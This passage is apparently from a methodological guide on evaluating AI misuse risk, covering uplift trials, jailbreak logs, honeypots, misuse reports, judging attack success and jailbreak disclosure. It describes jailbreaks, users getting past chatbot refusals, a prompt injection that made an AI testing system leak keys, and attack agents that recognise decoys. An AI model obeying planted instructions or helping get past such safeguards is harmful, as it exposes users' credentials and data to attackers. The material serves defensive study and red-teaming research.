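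Amazon's team counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a second round of testing it no longer exceeded the limits. This is evidence that the new safeguards helped, but it is weaker than evidence from arms tested at the same time, because anything else that changed between rounds could also have lowered the scores.

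A trial can also omit the group without AI. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices planned a dangerous laboratory procedure using either a new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. That comparison can help a developer judge how much releasing Beam would add to what is already available. But the report concludes that neither model provides material uplift to novices, and that conclusion requires a comparison with people who have no AI.

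Until recently even two-arm trials were unusual. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven leading developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. That trial had eight to ten people per group, and the group with AI access used a model without safeguards.

### How many people a trial needs

Harmful tasks are usually hard, so few people succeed in any arm, and it takes many participants to detect a difference between small percentages. If a and b are the true success rates in two arms of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

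n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

A trial with two arms would need about 860 people, and one with three arms about 1,300. The three-arm trial can need many more if safeguards prevent only part of the uplift, because the difference between the model with safeguards and the model without them is then smaller. If the unsafeguarded model raises success to 10% and safeguards bring it down to 7%, telling those two rates apart takes about 1,350 people in each arm.

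Few uplift studies have large samples. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

Active Site's trial shows that a reasonably planned study can still end up with too little statistical power. The team expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the workflow, and calculated that about 75 people per arm would give the trial 90% power to detect that difference. But the work was far harder for beginners than expert opinion and pilot tests had suggested. Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, and at that rate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

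A trial needs fewer participants when the task is easier. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 50% takes about 90 people per arm. The firm testing its email assistant could choose a task that about a third of novices complete without AI, though an easy task may leave out the step that stops real fraudsters. It could also grade each step separately, or give every participant several tasks and account for the correlation between one person's results.

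### Should a trial test for significance at all?

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the work, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about half the time.

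The team considers a formal test the wrong goal because participants differ so much in aptitude and motivation, and success is so hard to define. Instead of focusing on recruiting more people, it recommends "description over power", which means recording in detail what people do, where they get stuck and how the AI helps or misleads them. It also recommends dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, so that everyone provides data on every segment.

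Describing what happens in sessions is most useful for designing safeguards, because it can reveal options that a success rate would not. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that beginners depend on exact instructions for particular machines, and that refusing to give those instructions might hinder misuse.

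Their suggestion for sample size is less convincing. They propose that the AI group should be about as large as one divided by the probability that the attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group would have 100 people, which they say is enough to detect uplift that happens 1% of the time. But the probability that an attacker gives up is a different quantity from the frequency of uplift. And even if AI enables one person in 100 to succeed, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 95% chance requires about 300 people.

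*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. One of its 33 guidelines calls for a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The stricter limit protects a young field from false discoveries, but detecting the rise from 5% to 10% would require about 730 people per arm instead of about 430.

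A stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms, which may delay a useful product, but it makes a trial more likely to miss real uplift. In a decision about misuse, missing uplift is the more dangerous mistake, because the released model may help someone hurt people. A trial that is too small will usually find nothing significant, so before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how large an uplift the trial has ruled out. Active Site's main result ruled out an increase in workflow completion of more than about 2.6-fold, but it did not rule out a doubling.

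The two positions are closer than they seem, because the guidelines also ask researchers to report the effect size with its interval and to describe evidence by degrees of strength. Hong and colleagues tested their preregistered outcome and also traced how far each participant got. A firm that can afford only 20 participants should describe what those participants do and not present the lack of a significant result as reassurance, because claiming that safeguards work requires a larger trial.

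### Problems that practitioners report

Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems from their interviews in July and August 2025 and matched them with possible solutions. Only 16 of the 53 people they approached took part, and just one participant worked at an AI company, so the list may miss difficulties that developers know about.

The problem most specific to AI is that the model can change during the study. One interviewee noticed many more refusals from what was supposedly the same model. In a trial of safeguards, such a change would alter what is being tested. Active Site added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through its trial. Everyone in the AI arm got them at the same time, so the comparison with the control group stayed fair, but the result describes a changing set of models rather than any one model. Interviewees want developers to guarantee researchers a fixed version. A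 firm that can't get this guarantee could send the same test requests every day and check whether the refusal rate changes.

Members of the control group may also use AI, because they can come across it in search results or use it after hours, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, points out. Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 10%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it and benefits just as much. The control group's success rate becomes 6%, the apparent uplift falls from five percentage points to four, and the number of people needed per arm to detect it rises from about 430 to about 720.

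Active Site issued its own laptops and blocked AI tools on them and on the network. Only four of the 76 people in its control group later admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Interviewees also suggested keeping the groups apart so they don't exchange tips, and offering an amnesty at the end to people who admit breaking the rules. Researchers should report the results both with and without those who admit it, because people who cheat, or who admit to cheating, may differ from the rest.

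Deciding what tools the control group should have is also becoming harder. Ordinary software increasingly includes AI, so a group without any may no longer resemble real life. But if developers compare each new model only with the one before, they may miss a large change made up of small steps. Five releases that each add three points of uplift add 15 in total, yet the difference could be statistically insignificant in all five trials. Developers can guard against this by including a control group with the same tools in every trial.

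People's skill with AI varies greatly and is improving. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, yet use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. People who used them more were not detectably better at growing cells. In the computer-based study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. The proposed remedies are to measure people's skill beforehand, balance it between the arms and train those who lack it. Training also suits a misuse trial because developers usually want to know what people will be able to do with a model over the next few years, and trained participants are closer to future users than people who have hardly tried a chatbot.

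Participants know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try. Researchers can still hide the groups from graders, as Active Site, Amazon and others did. A trial with three arms can also hide from participants in the two AI arms which version they have, although refusals will give some of them a clue.

A trial can cover only some of the routes to harm. One interviewee stressed that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Recruits also stand in for real attackers, who may have quite different motives. Several organisations could build shared collections of tasks, which would let researchers cover more routes at lower cost.

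Another proposal is to use staged product launches. Companies often release a feature to some users before others, and if chance or a practical constraint decides who gets it first, researchers can compare those users with the ones still waiting. A provider could introduce a new safeguard this way and approximate the comparison between safeguarded and unsafeguarded arms with little extra effort. This would work only for misuse that is common enough to measure and not so dangerous that delaying the safeguard would be irresponsible.

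Developers' reports of these trials often omit basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week. Some researchers have negotiated contracts that guarantee their right to publish. Even a fully reported trial applies only to particular models at a particular time, and repeating it means recruiting new people, whereas a benchmark can simply be rerun.

The 2026 guidelines include a template for claims that makes these limits visible. A claim should state the participants, the task, the kind of AI access, the effect size and its uncertainty, what the control group used instead, and the period. Active Site's main result would then read: among beginners in a laboratory, access to mid-2025 models without safety classifiers multiplied completion of the workflow by an estimated 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with internet access alone, over eight weeks. This wording makes clear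 that the result is not about safeguards. No one has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better trials.

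## Records of real use and real attacks

To learn what people attempt when nobody has recruited them, a firm can use chatbot conversation logs, user surveys, decoy systems that record whoever attacks them, and AI developers' reports of misuse they have stopped, though each source misses different people.

| Record | What it contains | What it lacks | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Users' messages and the model's replies | What the user wanted, and what they did with the answer | Rude users can look like attackers, and polite attackers like ordinary users |
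| Surveys | What people remember trying, and why | The messages themselves, and whether they worked | Misses people who forget or won't admit what they did |
| Decoy systems | Requests from anyone who finds the decoy | Who the attacker is and what else they are attacking | Too many automated scans, too few careful attackers |
| Misuse reports | Activity on accounts that a developer caught | Attackers it missed, and their work on other services | Favours misuse that is easy to detect or interesting to publish |

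### What chatbot users type

Most jailbreak attempts in chatbot logs look much like ordinary conversation. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public collections containing 2,224,629 conversations. Over 90% came from general chatbot users. The rest came from participants at two DEF CON hacker conferences and from a site where people shared their ChatGPT conversations.

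The team classified the conversations with software that scores how toxic a text is. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. This produced 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, together 5% of the total. The team then sampled 103,981 conversations, spread across the collections and outcomes, and compared the users' messages on 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading, and how well a small language model could predict the text.

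With so many messages, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the team relied on a measure of effect size called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(J > N) − P(J < N)

Here J is the complexity of a randomly chosen jailbreak message and N is that of a randomly chosen normal one. A δ of 0 means neither tends to be more complex, and a δ of 1 means every jailbreak is more complex than every normal message. Only three of the 36 comparisons between types of conversation had an absolute δ above 0.15. The largest was 0.20, for length, so a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal message about 60% of the time.

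Creo and colleagues infer that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become, and that defenders may therefore not face an endless arms race. The data don't support such a broad conclusion. Someone who disguises a dangerous request as a chemistry lesson may use no toxic words, so their conversation would count as normal even if the jailbreak worked, while a user who merely swears at the chatbot would count as a failed jailbreaker. The comparison group may therefore include the most elaborate attacks.

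A second study suggests that the count depends heavily on the definition. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) counted a jailbreak only if it could be reused with any harmful request. They found 54 (0.3%) in about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, one of the six collections. They read only the prompts that drew a toxic answer from a test model, so they probably missed some. Even so, much of the 5% in the larger analysis may be rude messages or plain requests for offensive text.

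A message's complexity is also a poor measure of the ingenuity behind it, because an expert may spend a day finding one short sentence that works, while a beginner can paste in a long, intricate jailbreak in seconds.

The statistical argument for a limit is weak too. The team tested whether complexity follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common, and found that it never did. But many other distributions have no upper limit either. Under an exponential distribution, for example, the chance of exceeding any value x is e^(−λx), which never reaches zero. The result means that extremely complex messages are rarer than a power law would predict, but it doesn't show that people can't write them.

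It is safer to conclude only that people who casually try to get round a chatbot's limits mostly do so in ordinary language. Determined criminals are unlikely to use a service that collects conversations for publication, so the logs contain little evidence about them. Creo and colleagues warn that researchers could develop more sophisticated attacks that ordinary users could copy.

### How quickly a record ages

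Jailbreaks can change without becoming more complex. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% by the end. A detector that was retrained every week, using its own predictions as labels, missed 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts.

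Most of this history is simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 originals on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The team drew ten a day, assuming that half of users pick a jailbreak in proportion to its total votes and half in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. Votes don't directly measure use, so the real rate of change could have been faster or slower. The simulated attackers also didn't try to evade the detector, though real ones might.

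The direction of the result is still believable, and it matters to anyone who builds a test from old attacks. If a firm tests its email assistant with injections collected last year, and the supplier trained its filter on the same ones, the filter will look better than it is. The firm should record when each attack first appeared, report results for the newest ones separately, and collect more examples shortly before the study begins.

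### Asking users what they have tried

Surveys let researchers ask people why they sent a message, which they can't learn from logs. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these regular users, 906 completed the main survey and passed the quality checks.

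The questionnaire asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the person had tried to make it produce what it had refused. It didn't use the word "jailbreak". Of the 834 people covered by the published percentages, 42% remembered a refusal and 28% had tried to get past one, which is about two in three of those who remembered a refusal. If the sample is representative, about one UK adult in ten had tried to get past a refusal by mid-2024.

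About 32% of the men and 16% of the women had tried it. Age made no significant difference. People who thought they knew a lot about chatbots were more likely to have tried, but a statistical model that combined such traits couldn't predict who would. The three motives offered as answers were almost equally common: entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits, and getting particular information.

Most of these people aren't really attackers. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. The survey also misses some real jailbreakers, because anyone whose first attempt worked would have had no refusal to report. People with criminal aims have little reason to admit them in a five-minute survey that pays 75p.

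Prompts from online forums suggest that some people want explicit content, a motive that the survey didn't offer as an answer. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 forum prompts that an earlier dataset had labelled as jailbreaks and set aside 1,036 as role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to draw out such content. Only about a third of the prompts were reusable jailbreaks.

The survey also describes people who might become victims of prompt injection. Of the 601 participants who used a chatbot at work, 39% had given it material they hadn't created, and 24% had connected it to another program, such as their calendar or email. The 12% who had done both were the most exposed, since an attacker could reach the chatbot through the material and then act through the program. That last share may well have risen since 2024, as assistants that act through other software have become more common.

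### Decoys that wait for attackers

A *honeypot* is a decoy system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so its owner can treat every visitor as suspicious. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) put four honeypots online for 84 days in summer 2026. They imitated servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting AI models on one's own computers, but gave prepared answers instead of running a model. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

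About 79% of requests were only for the server's software version or list of models. About 56,000 more went to the supposed models, and most of these were trivial, such as a multiplication or a request to repeat a word, probably to check that a model was there. Only 19 were for something like drug-making instructions. Other visitors tried to steal passwords and access keys, install software that mines cryptocurrency, or get the model to read and write files. People who find an unprotected AI server seem to want the computer and its credentials more than forbidden text.

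The decoys are less informative about persistence. A typical address sent a decoy two or three requests, but one sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the total. A few kept returning for almost all 84 days. These numbers reflect automated scripts more than human patience, and they depend on the decoy. The two simplest decoys, which always gave the same answers, received 203,303 requests, while the two that could adapt their answers received 87,584 from a similar number of addresses. Some scripts may have kept retrying because the fixed answers failed their checks. Since nobody could succeed against a decoy without a model, the study can't show how long a successful attack takes.

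The attacks a decoy attracts also depend on what it imitates. The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. In a separate experiment in 2025, it found no targeted attacks on its decoys for MCP, a protocol that connects AI agents to tools. That may have changed since. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the company's decoys for AI infrastructure in 2026. Some attackers used exposed AI servers to run their own attack agents against other organisations. Zenity sells protection against such attacks, so independent measurements would be useful.

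Attackers increasingly use AI agents, and a decoy's owner can't easily tell an agent from a person or a script. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) hid prompt injections in decoy servers and timed the responses to try to detect agents. Newer agents are better at ignoring planted instructions, so in *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that make a visitor supply information, such as a written reason for a change, before giving out fake credentials. They could tell which of 15 models was behind an agent about 90% of the time, using the model name it gave or, failing that, its writing style. They ran these agents themselves, so the result doesn't show how many real attackers use AI agents.

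Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that correctly identified decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions included the right clues, and in 19% without them. If agents left every decoy they recognised, only 3% of those given the clues would stay, compared with 81% of those without. Even if both kinds were equally common, the agents given the clues, which a firm should worry about most, would make up less than 4% of those the decoy recorded attacking.

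### What developers catch

A developer can follow an account for weeks and read what its owner asks for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of the account holders used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but these users tended to be the most dangerous. About 80% used Claude Code, an AI agent, so red teamers who have to work without one are a poor model of this group.

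The analysis covers only accounts with enough recorded activity to classify, which leaves out anyone who asked one suspicious question and went elsewhere. Selection also complicates its main trend. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. How much better it would need to be follows from a simple relation:

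odds among reported accounts = odds among all attackers × (chance of reporting a higher-risk account ÷ chance of reporting a lower-risk one)

The ratio of higher-risk to lower-risk accounts among those documented rose from 0.50 (0.335 ÷ 0.665) to 1.28 (0.561 ÷ 0.439). If Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts relative to lower-risk ones, that could explain the whole increase, even if the attackers hadn't changed. That would be a big improvement in six months, so some of the rise is probably real, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much.

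According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds its cases through automated tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. Misuse is harder to find when the requests look innocent. In a scam described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), criminals posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets, which needs no jailbreak. A study of scam emails would therefore be more realistic if novices had to keep up a whole correspondence with a victim instead of getting the model to write one obviously fraudulent message.

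The same report shows why a refusal is weak evidence that an attacker gave up. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. If the user hadn't come back, OpenAI would have had only the refusal on record. OpenAI's evidence of harm is just as indirect. A romance scam seemed to be taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI based that estimate on what the scammers typed and couldn't verify it.

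Persistence doesn't guarantee success. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who planned to keep fake accounts running for a long time and prepared backups in case they lost any, but most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no response.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes the most persistent attackers. A Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, and copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. A political hacker used stolen access keys to run a campaign for a month. A third attacker, seeking money, planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system that made it reveal its keys to several providers' models, then tried similar techniques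 on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. This attacker ultimately wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen routes to it failed.

The planted instructions are a real case of prompt injection with a clear motive. But Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse", so nobody can use them to estimate how many attackers work this way.

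A firm can measure the detection bias in its own records by checking a random sample of the messages its filter let through. Suppose the filter flags 200 of 100,000 incoming messages, and 120 of those are real injections. Staff then read 1,000 of the unflagged messages and find two more. That suggests about 200 missed injections, so the filter caught about 120 of 320, or 38%. With only two found, the number missed could plausibly be from 24 to 720, and the share caught from 14% to 83%. A larger sample would narrow the range, and the missed messages would be good material for a user study.

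### Turning the records into a study

These records are too biased to tell a firm what proportion of its attackers are curious, opportunistic or persistent. They are more useful for deciding what each kind of participant should try to do, with which tools and for how long. For the email assistant, a study might include three groups:

| Participants | Task | Tools and time |
|---|---|---|
| Curious employees | Get the assistant to do something it has just refused | Their own words, about half an hour |
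| Opportunistic criminals | Send a message that makes the assistant reveal a password or change a supplier's bank details | Published attacks and an AI agent, half a day per target, free to switch |
| A persistent group | Copy a whole mailbox, or redirect a payment without anyone noticing | AI agents, with notes and code kept between sessions, for a month |

The half-hour for employees is a guess that a pilot should check. Of the people in the UK survey who had tried to get past a refusal, about half had tried only once, but nobody recorded how long they spent. There is slightly more evidence for the half-day for opportunists. Thirty companies in four days comes to about three hours each if the attacker attacked them one at a time, and longer if AI agents worked on several at once.

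Few firms can pay a team to attack their assistant for a month. A firm can approximate this more cheaply by hiring two or three experts for one day a week over the month and letting them build on earlier work. If they haven't broken the assistant by the end, the firm should report that each expert spent four days trying without success, rather than call the assistant "secure".

Participants in the opportunist group should be able to leave the assistant for another target, because real attackers can. The study should log when they leave, what they had tried and where they go. If most opportunists move on within an hour, the assistant has some protection against them, even if a persistent attacker would eventually get through.

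The firm should recruit enough people in each group to report each group's results separately. A combined average would depend on how many people the firm happened to recruit from each group. Weighting the groups by their shares in a misuse report would instead make the average reflect that report's detection bias.

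## Scoring attempts and protecting the people involved

When a red teamer sends the email assistant a hostile message, a program, an AI model or a person has to decide whether the attack worked. The most reliable method is usually a program that checks what the assistant did. If the attacker wanted to change a supplier's bank details, the program can look up the account number in the payment records. People also find such cases easy to judge. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, two annotators who had a definite success criterion and a log of the agent's actions agreed on 97 of 100 cases.

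A program can still apply the wrong rule. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. An attack that stole a password but left the user's work unfinished would not have counted, even though a real firm would have lost the password. The organisers let participants appeal to human judges, a sensible precaution with any automatic rule.

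When the harm is in the text a model writes, there may be no record that a program can check. Researchers then ask people to read the replies or have another model judge them using a rubric. Only the second method is cheap enough for the hundreds of thousands of attempts that a public contest can produce.

### How judging errors change the result

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 attempts succeed. The judge recognises all 100 successes, but it also wrongly passes 1% of the 9,900 failures, which adds 99 false ones. The study reports 199 successes, or about 2%. The judge was right 99% of the time and still doubled the success rate. In general,

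reported rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

where t is the true success rate, s is the share of successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly passes.

False successes distort the measured success rate more when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes (f = 1%). If a new filter cut the true success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall only from about 2% to 1.1%, so a tenfold improvement would look less than twofold. Errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If they are independent, a participant who fails 100 times has a 63% chance of being credited with at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In a long contest, judging errors could account for most of the attackers recorded as ever succeeding.

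The remedy that takes the least work is for people to check every attempt that the judge passed. In the example, they would read 199 replies instead of 10,000 and could remove all the false successes. They should also read a random sample of the rejected attempts to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 596 replies. The precision and recall figures in the paper imply these success rates for the same replies:

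| Judge | Replies counted as successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Human majority | 45% |
| Classifier trained to detect harmful replies | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a rubric | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a rubric | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a rubric | 3% |

The three models with a rubric are small and old, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a leading current model would probably do better. But readers can't tell much from a study's success rate without knowing which judge it used.

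Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of replies it labels harmful that really are. This works only if researchers measure precision on their own study's data. The classifier's precision was 83.5% on a set in which nearly half the replies were harmful, and it wrongly labeled about 16% of the harmless ones as harmful. In a study where 1% of attempts succeed, it would count about 17% as successes. Multiplying that by 0.835 gives 14%, still far above the true rate of 1%.

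Attacks can make replies harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested four safety judges on replies that people had labelled, half of them harmful. The judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The test was unusually hard because the team had labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals, so the error rate doesn't apply to replies in general. But the result does mean that a second automated judge is a poor way to check the successes a first one reports. Nearly all the judges sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, so a vote among several may not help.

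Judging errors can also favour one supplier over another. When Gao added a sentence of refusal before harmful text, the three models that judged with a rubric reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while the classifier hardly ever did. A study that used one of those models as a judge could make an assistant that apologises before complying look safer than one that simply complies. The added refusal also misled a human annotator in two of the 80 altered replies that Gao had people check.

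### When human judges disagree

Human annotators often can't reach a verdict, even when the subject is simple. NIST (2025) ran a pilot in which people talked to chatbots about television, meals and travel, and annotators judged whether each chatbot had broken its rules. Before calibration to a common standard, the annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The violation rate was therefore between 25%, if none of the undecided cases were violations, and 40%, if all of them were.

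The calibrated set had 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers, so 18% were "yes". It was much smaller than the original set, so the drop in the rate may partly reflect which conversations it included. These figures count answers rather than conversations, since more than one annotator could assess the same conversation.

NIST's definition may have made the question harder to answer, because it counted a chatbot as breaking the rules if it either revealed something forbidden or withheld something permitted. A firm should ask about these separately, since the first is a failure of robustness and the second makes the chatbot less useful to legitimate users. It should also keep "unable to determine" as an answer and report how often annotators chose it.

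NIST asked its red teamers how many of their attacks had worked and how often success was obvious. A firm could ask its participants to mark each attempt they believe succeeded, then review the attempts on which they and the judge disagree.

Two judges sometimes appear to disagree because they assessed different things. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal et al., 2025) describes a 2025 tournament in which five university teams built bots to attack coding assistants built by five other teams. A program first checked the assistants' code for security weaknesses, and the attacker won the conversation if the program found one of at least medium severity. Three cybersecurity experts reviewed only the remaining conversations and decided by majority whether the assistant had helped with a malicious request.

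*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) breaks down one attacking team's scores. In the second tournament, the program credited the team with about 290 successes in 1,000 conversations, and the experts credited it with about 75. (The paper's text says 85, but its table implies 75.) The experts never saw the conversations the program had flagged, so their lower count doesn't mean they overruled it. Against one assistant, the program counted 30% of conversations as successes and the experts counted none. That assistant was evidently good at refusing malicious requests but bad at writing secure code, which a combined success rate would hide.

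The order of judging also affects the experts' figures. Against the weakest assistant, they credited 39 successes, which is 19.5% of all 200 conversations but 36% of the 108 they read, because the program had already removed the other 92. To find out whether two judges really disagree, a firm should give both the same random sample.

Sahai and colleagues made the experts' job easier by having them judge the request more than the reply. An attack counted as successful if the request was malicious and the assistant answered with any code. Experts can apply this rule quickly and consistently, but it counts useless or harmless code as a success. The organisers also required attacks to be in English so that the annotators could understand them, which meant the tournament couldn't show how the assistants handled attacks in other languages.

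### Harmless stand-ins

Like misuse trials, red-teaming studies can use harmless stand-ins. NIST's red teamers tried to make a chatbot reveal the endings of television series, which stood in for private, proprietary and dangerous information. Anybody can take part in such a study, and annotators don't need a security clearance or a biology degree. The researchers can also publish the results without helping criminals.

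The main drawback of a harmless stand-in is that the study may test a different safeguard. Refusal training and filters aimed at weapons don't cover sitcom spoilers. A chatbot that keeps spoilers secret is probably just following an instruction, so its score is little evidence of how well it would guard instructions for making a poison. Participants may also try less hard for a spoiler than a criminal would for something valuable. A few vetted experts can check a stand-in by attacking several systems with both the harmless and the dangerous requests. If the systems rank differently on the two kinds of request, the stand-in is a poor guide to which system is safer.

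Testing the email assistant requires much less compromise. The researcher can invent a supplier, open a test account and put a worthless password in the inbox. The assistant reads the same kind of message and takes the same action as it would in a real fraud, but nobody loses money.

### Protecting participants and annotators

An ethics committee should see the planted messages, the tools the assistant can use and the plan for stopping the study if something goes wrong. Participants who play the office worker can't consent to an attack they don't know about, so researchers should debrief them as soon as their session ends and let them withdraw their data. The inbox should contain only invented information, so that an attack that works better than expected exposes nobody. If the participants are the firm's own staff, their managers shouldn't see individual results, so that paying a fake invoice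 in the study can't affect an employee's performance review.

Red teamers and annotators may read violent, sexual or otherwise upsetting material for hours. Gao's annotators knew what they would be reading, took part voluntarily and could stop at any time. Such safeguards are needed even when the assigned scenario is harmless, because a participant looking for spoilers might well get harmful replies too. NIST asked its red teamers whether they had obtained harmful replies outside the assigned scenario. Sahai and colleagues used bots as attackers because real users might have seen unsafe replies, but this meant they collected no evidence of how people attack.

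Researchers also have to decide what to do with dangerous replies. Horal and colleagues neither ran nor kept any working malicious code, and Gao published totals without the harmful texts. Deleting every reply immediately would prevent researchers from correcting scoring errors later. A firm could instead encrypt the replies, give access only to the people who score them, and set a date for deletion.

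Some material, such as child sexual abuse images, is illegal to possess even for research. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that only one gave guidance on such material. Participants should know before they start that if they encounter any, they must stop, make no copies and contact a named person.

### Permission to attack

Attacking a model usually breaks its provider's terms of use, even if the attacker means well. A firm can authorise red teamers to attack its email assistant, but it can't authorise attacks on another company's model that the assistant runs on. It should get written permission from both the assistant's supplier and the model's developer, listing the accounts, dates and methods involved. Scoring can also interrupt a study. Schwinn and colleagues found that sending harmful text to commercial models for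 judgement often led to account suspensions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a *safe harbour*, a promise to protect testers from legal claims and account suspensions if they follow agreed rules. Suspensions are included because a red teamer who loses access to the model can't keep testing it, even if protected from lawsuits. Testers would have to disclose their findings responsibly and not take or misuse sensitive data. Developers could offer this protection by contract without waiting for a new law.

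### Reporting successful attacks

Testers who find a serious weakness have a duty to tell someone who can fix it, but this can be difficult. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, of which three accepted anonymous reports and eight shared reports with other organisations. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the team that they needed to know the model's version and how the tester had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. The team built a free tool that produces one standard report and can send it to several organisations. The team consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

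Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make a broader case for reform in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They argue that many developers offer no proper way to report a jailbreak, that bounty programmes silence participants with sweeping non-disclosure agreements, and that developers use secret standards to judge how severe their own failures are. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

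They want developers to publish their grading standards and let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports and alert every affected developer at once. Software security has had a similar body since 1988.

Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long a fix takes, a button for rating a single response is a poor way to describe a method that works on hundreds of requests.

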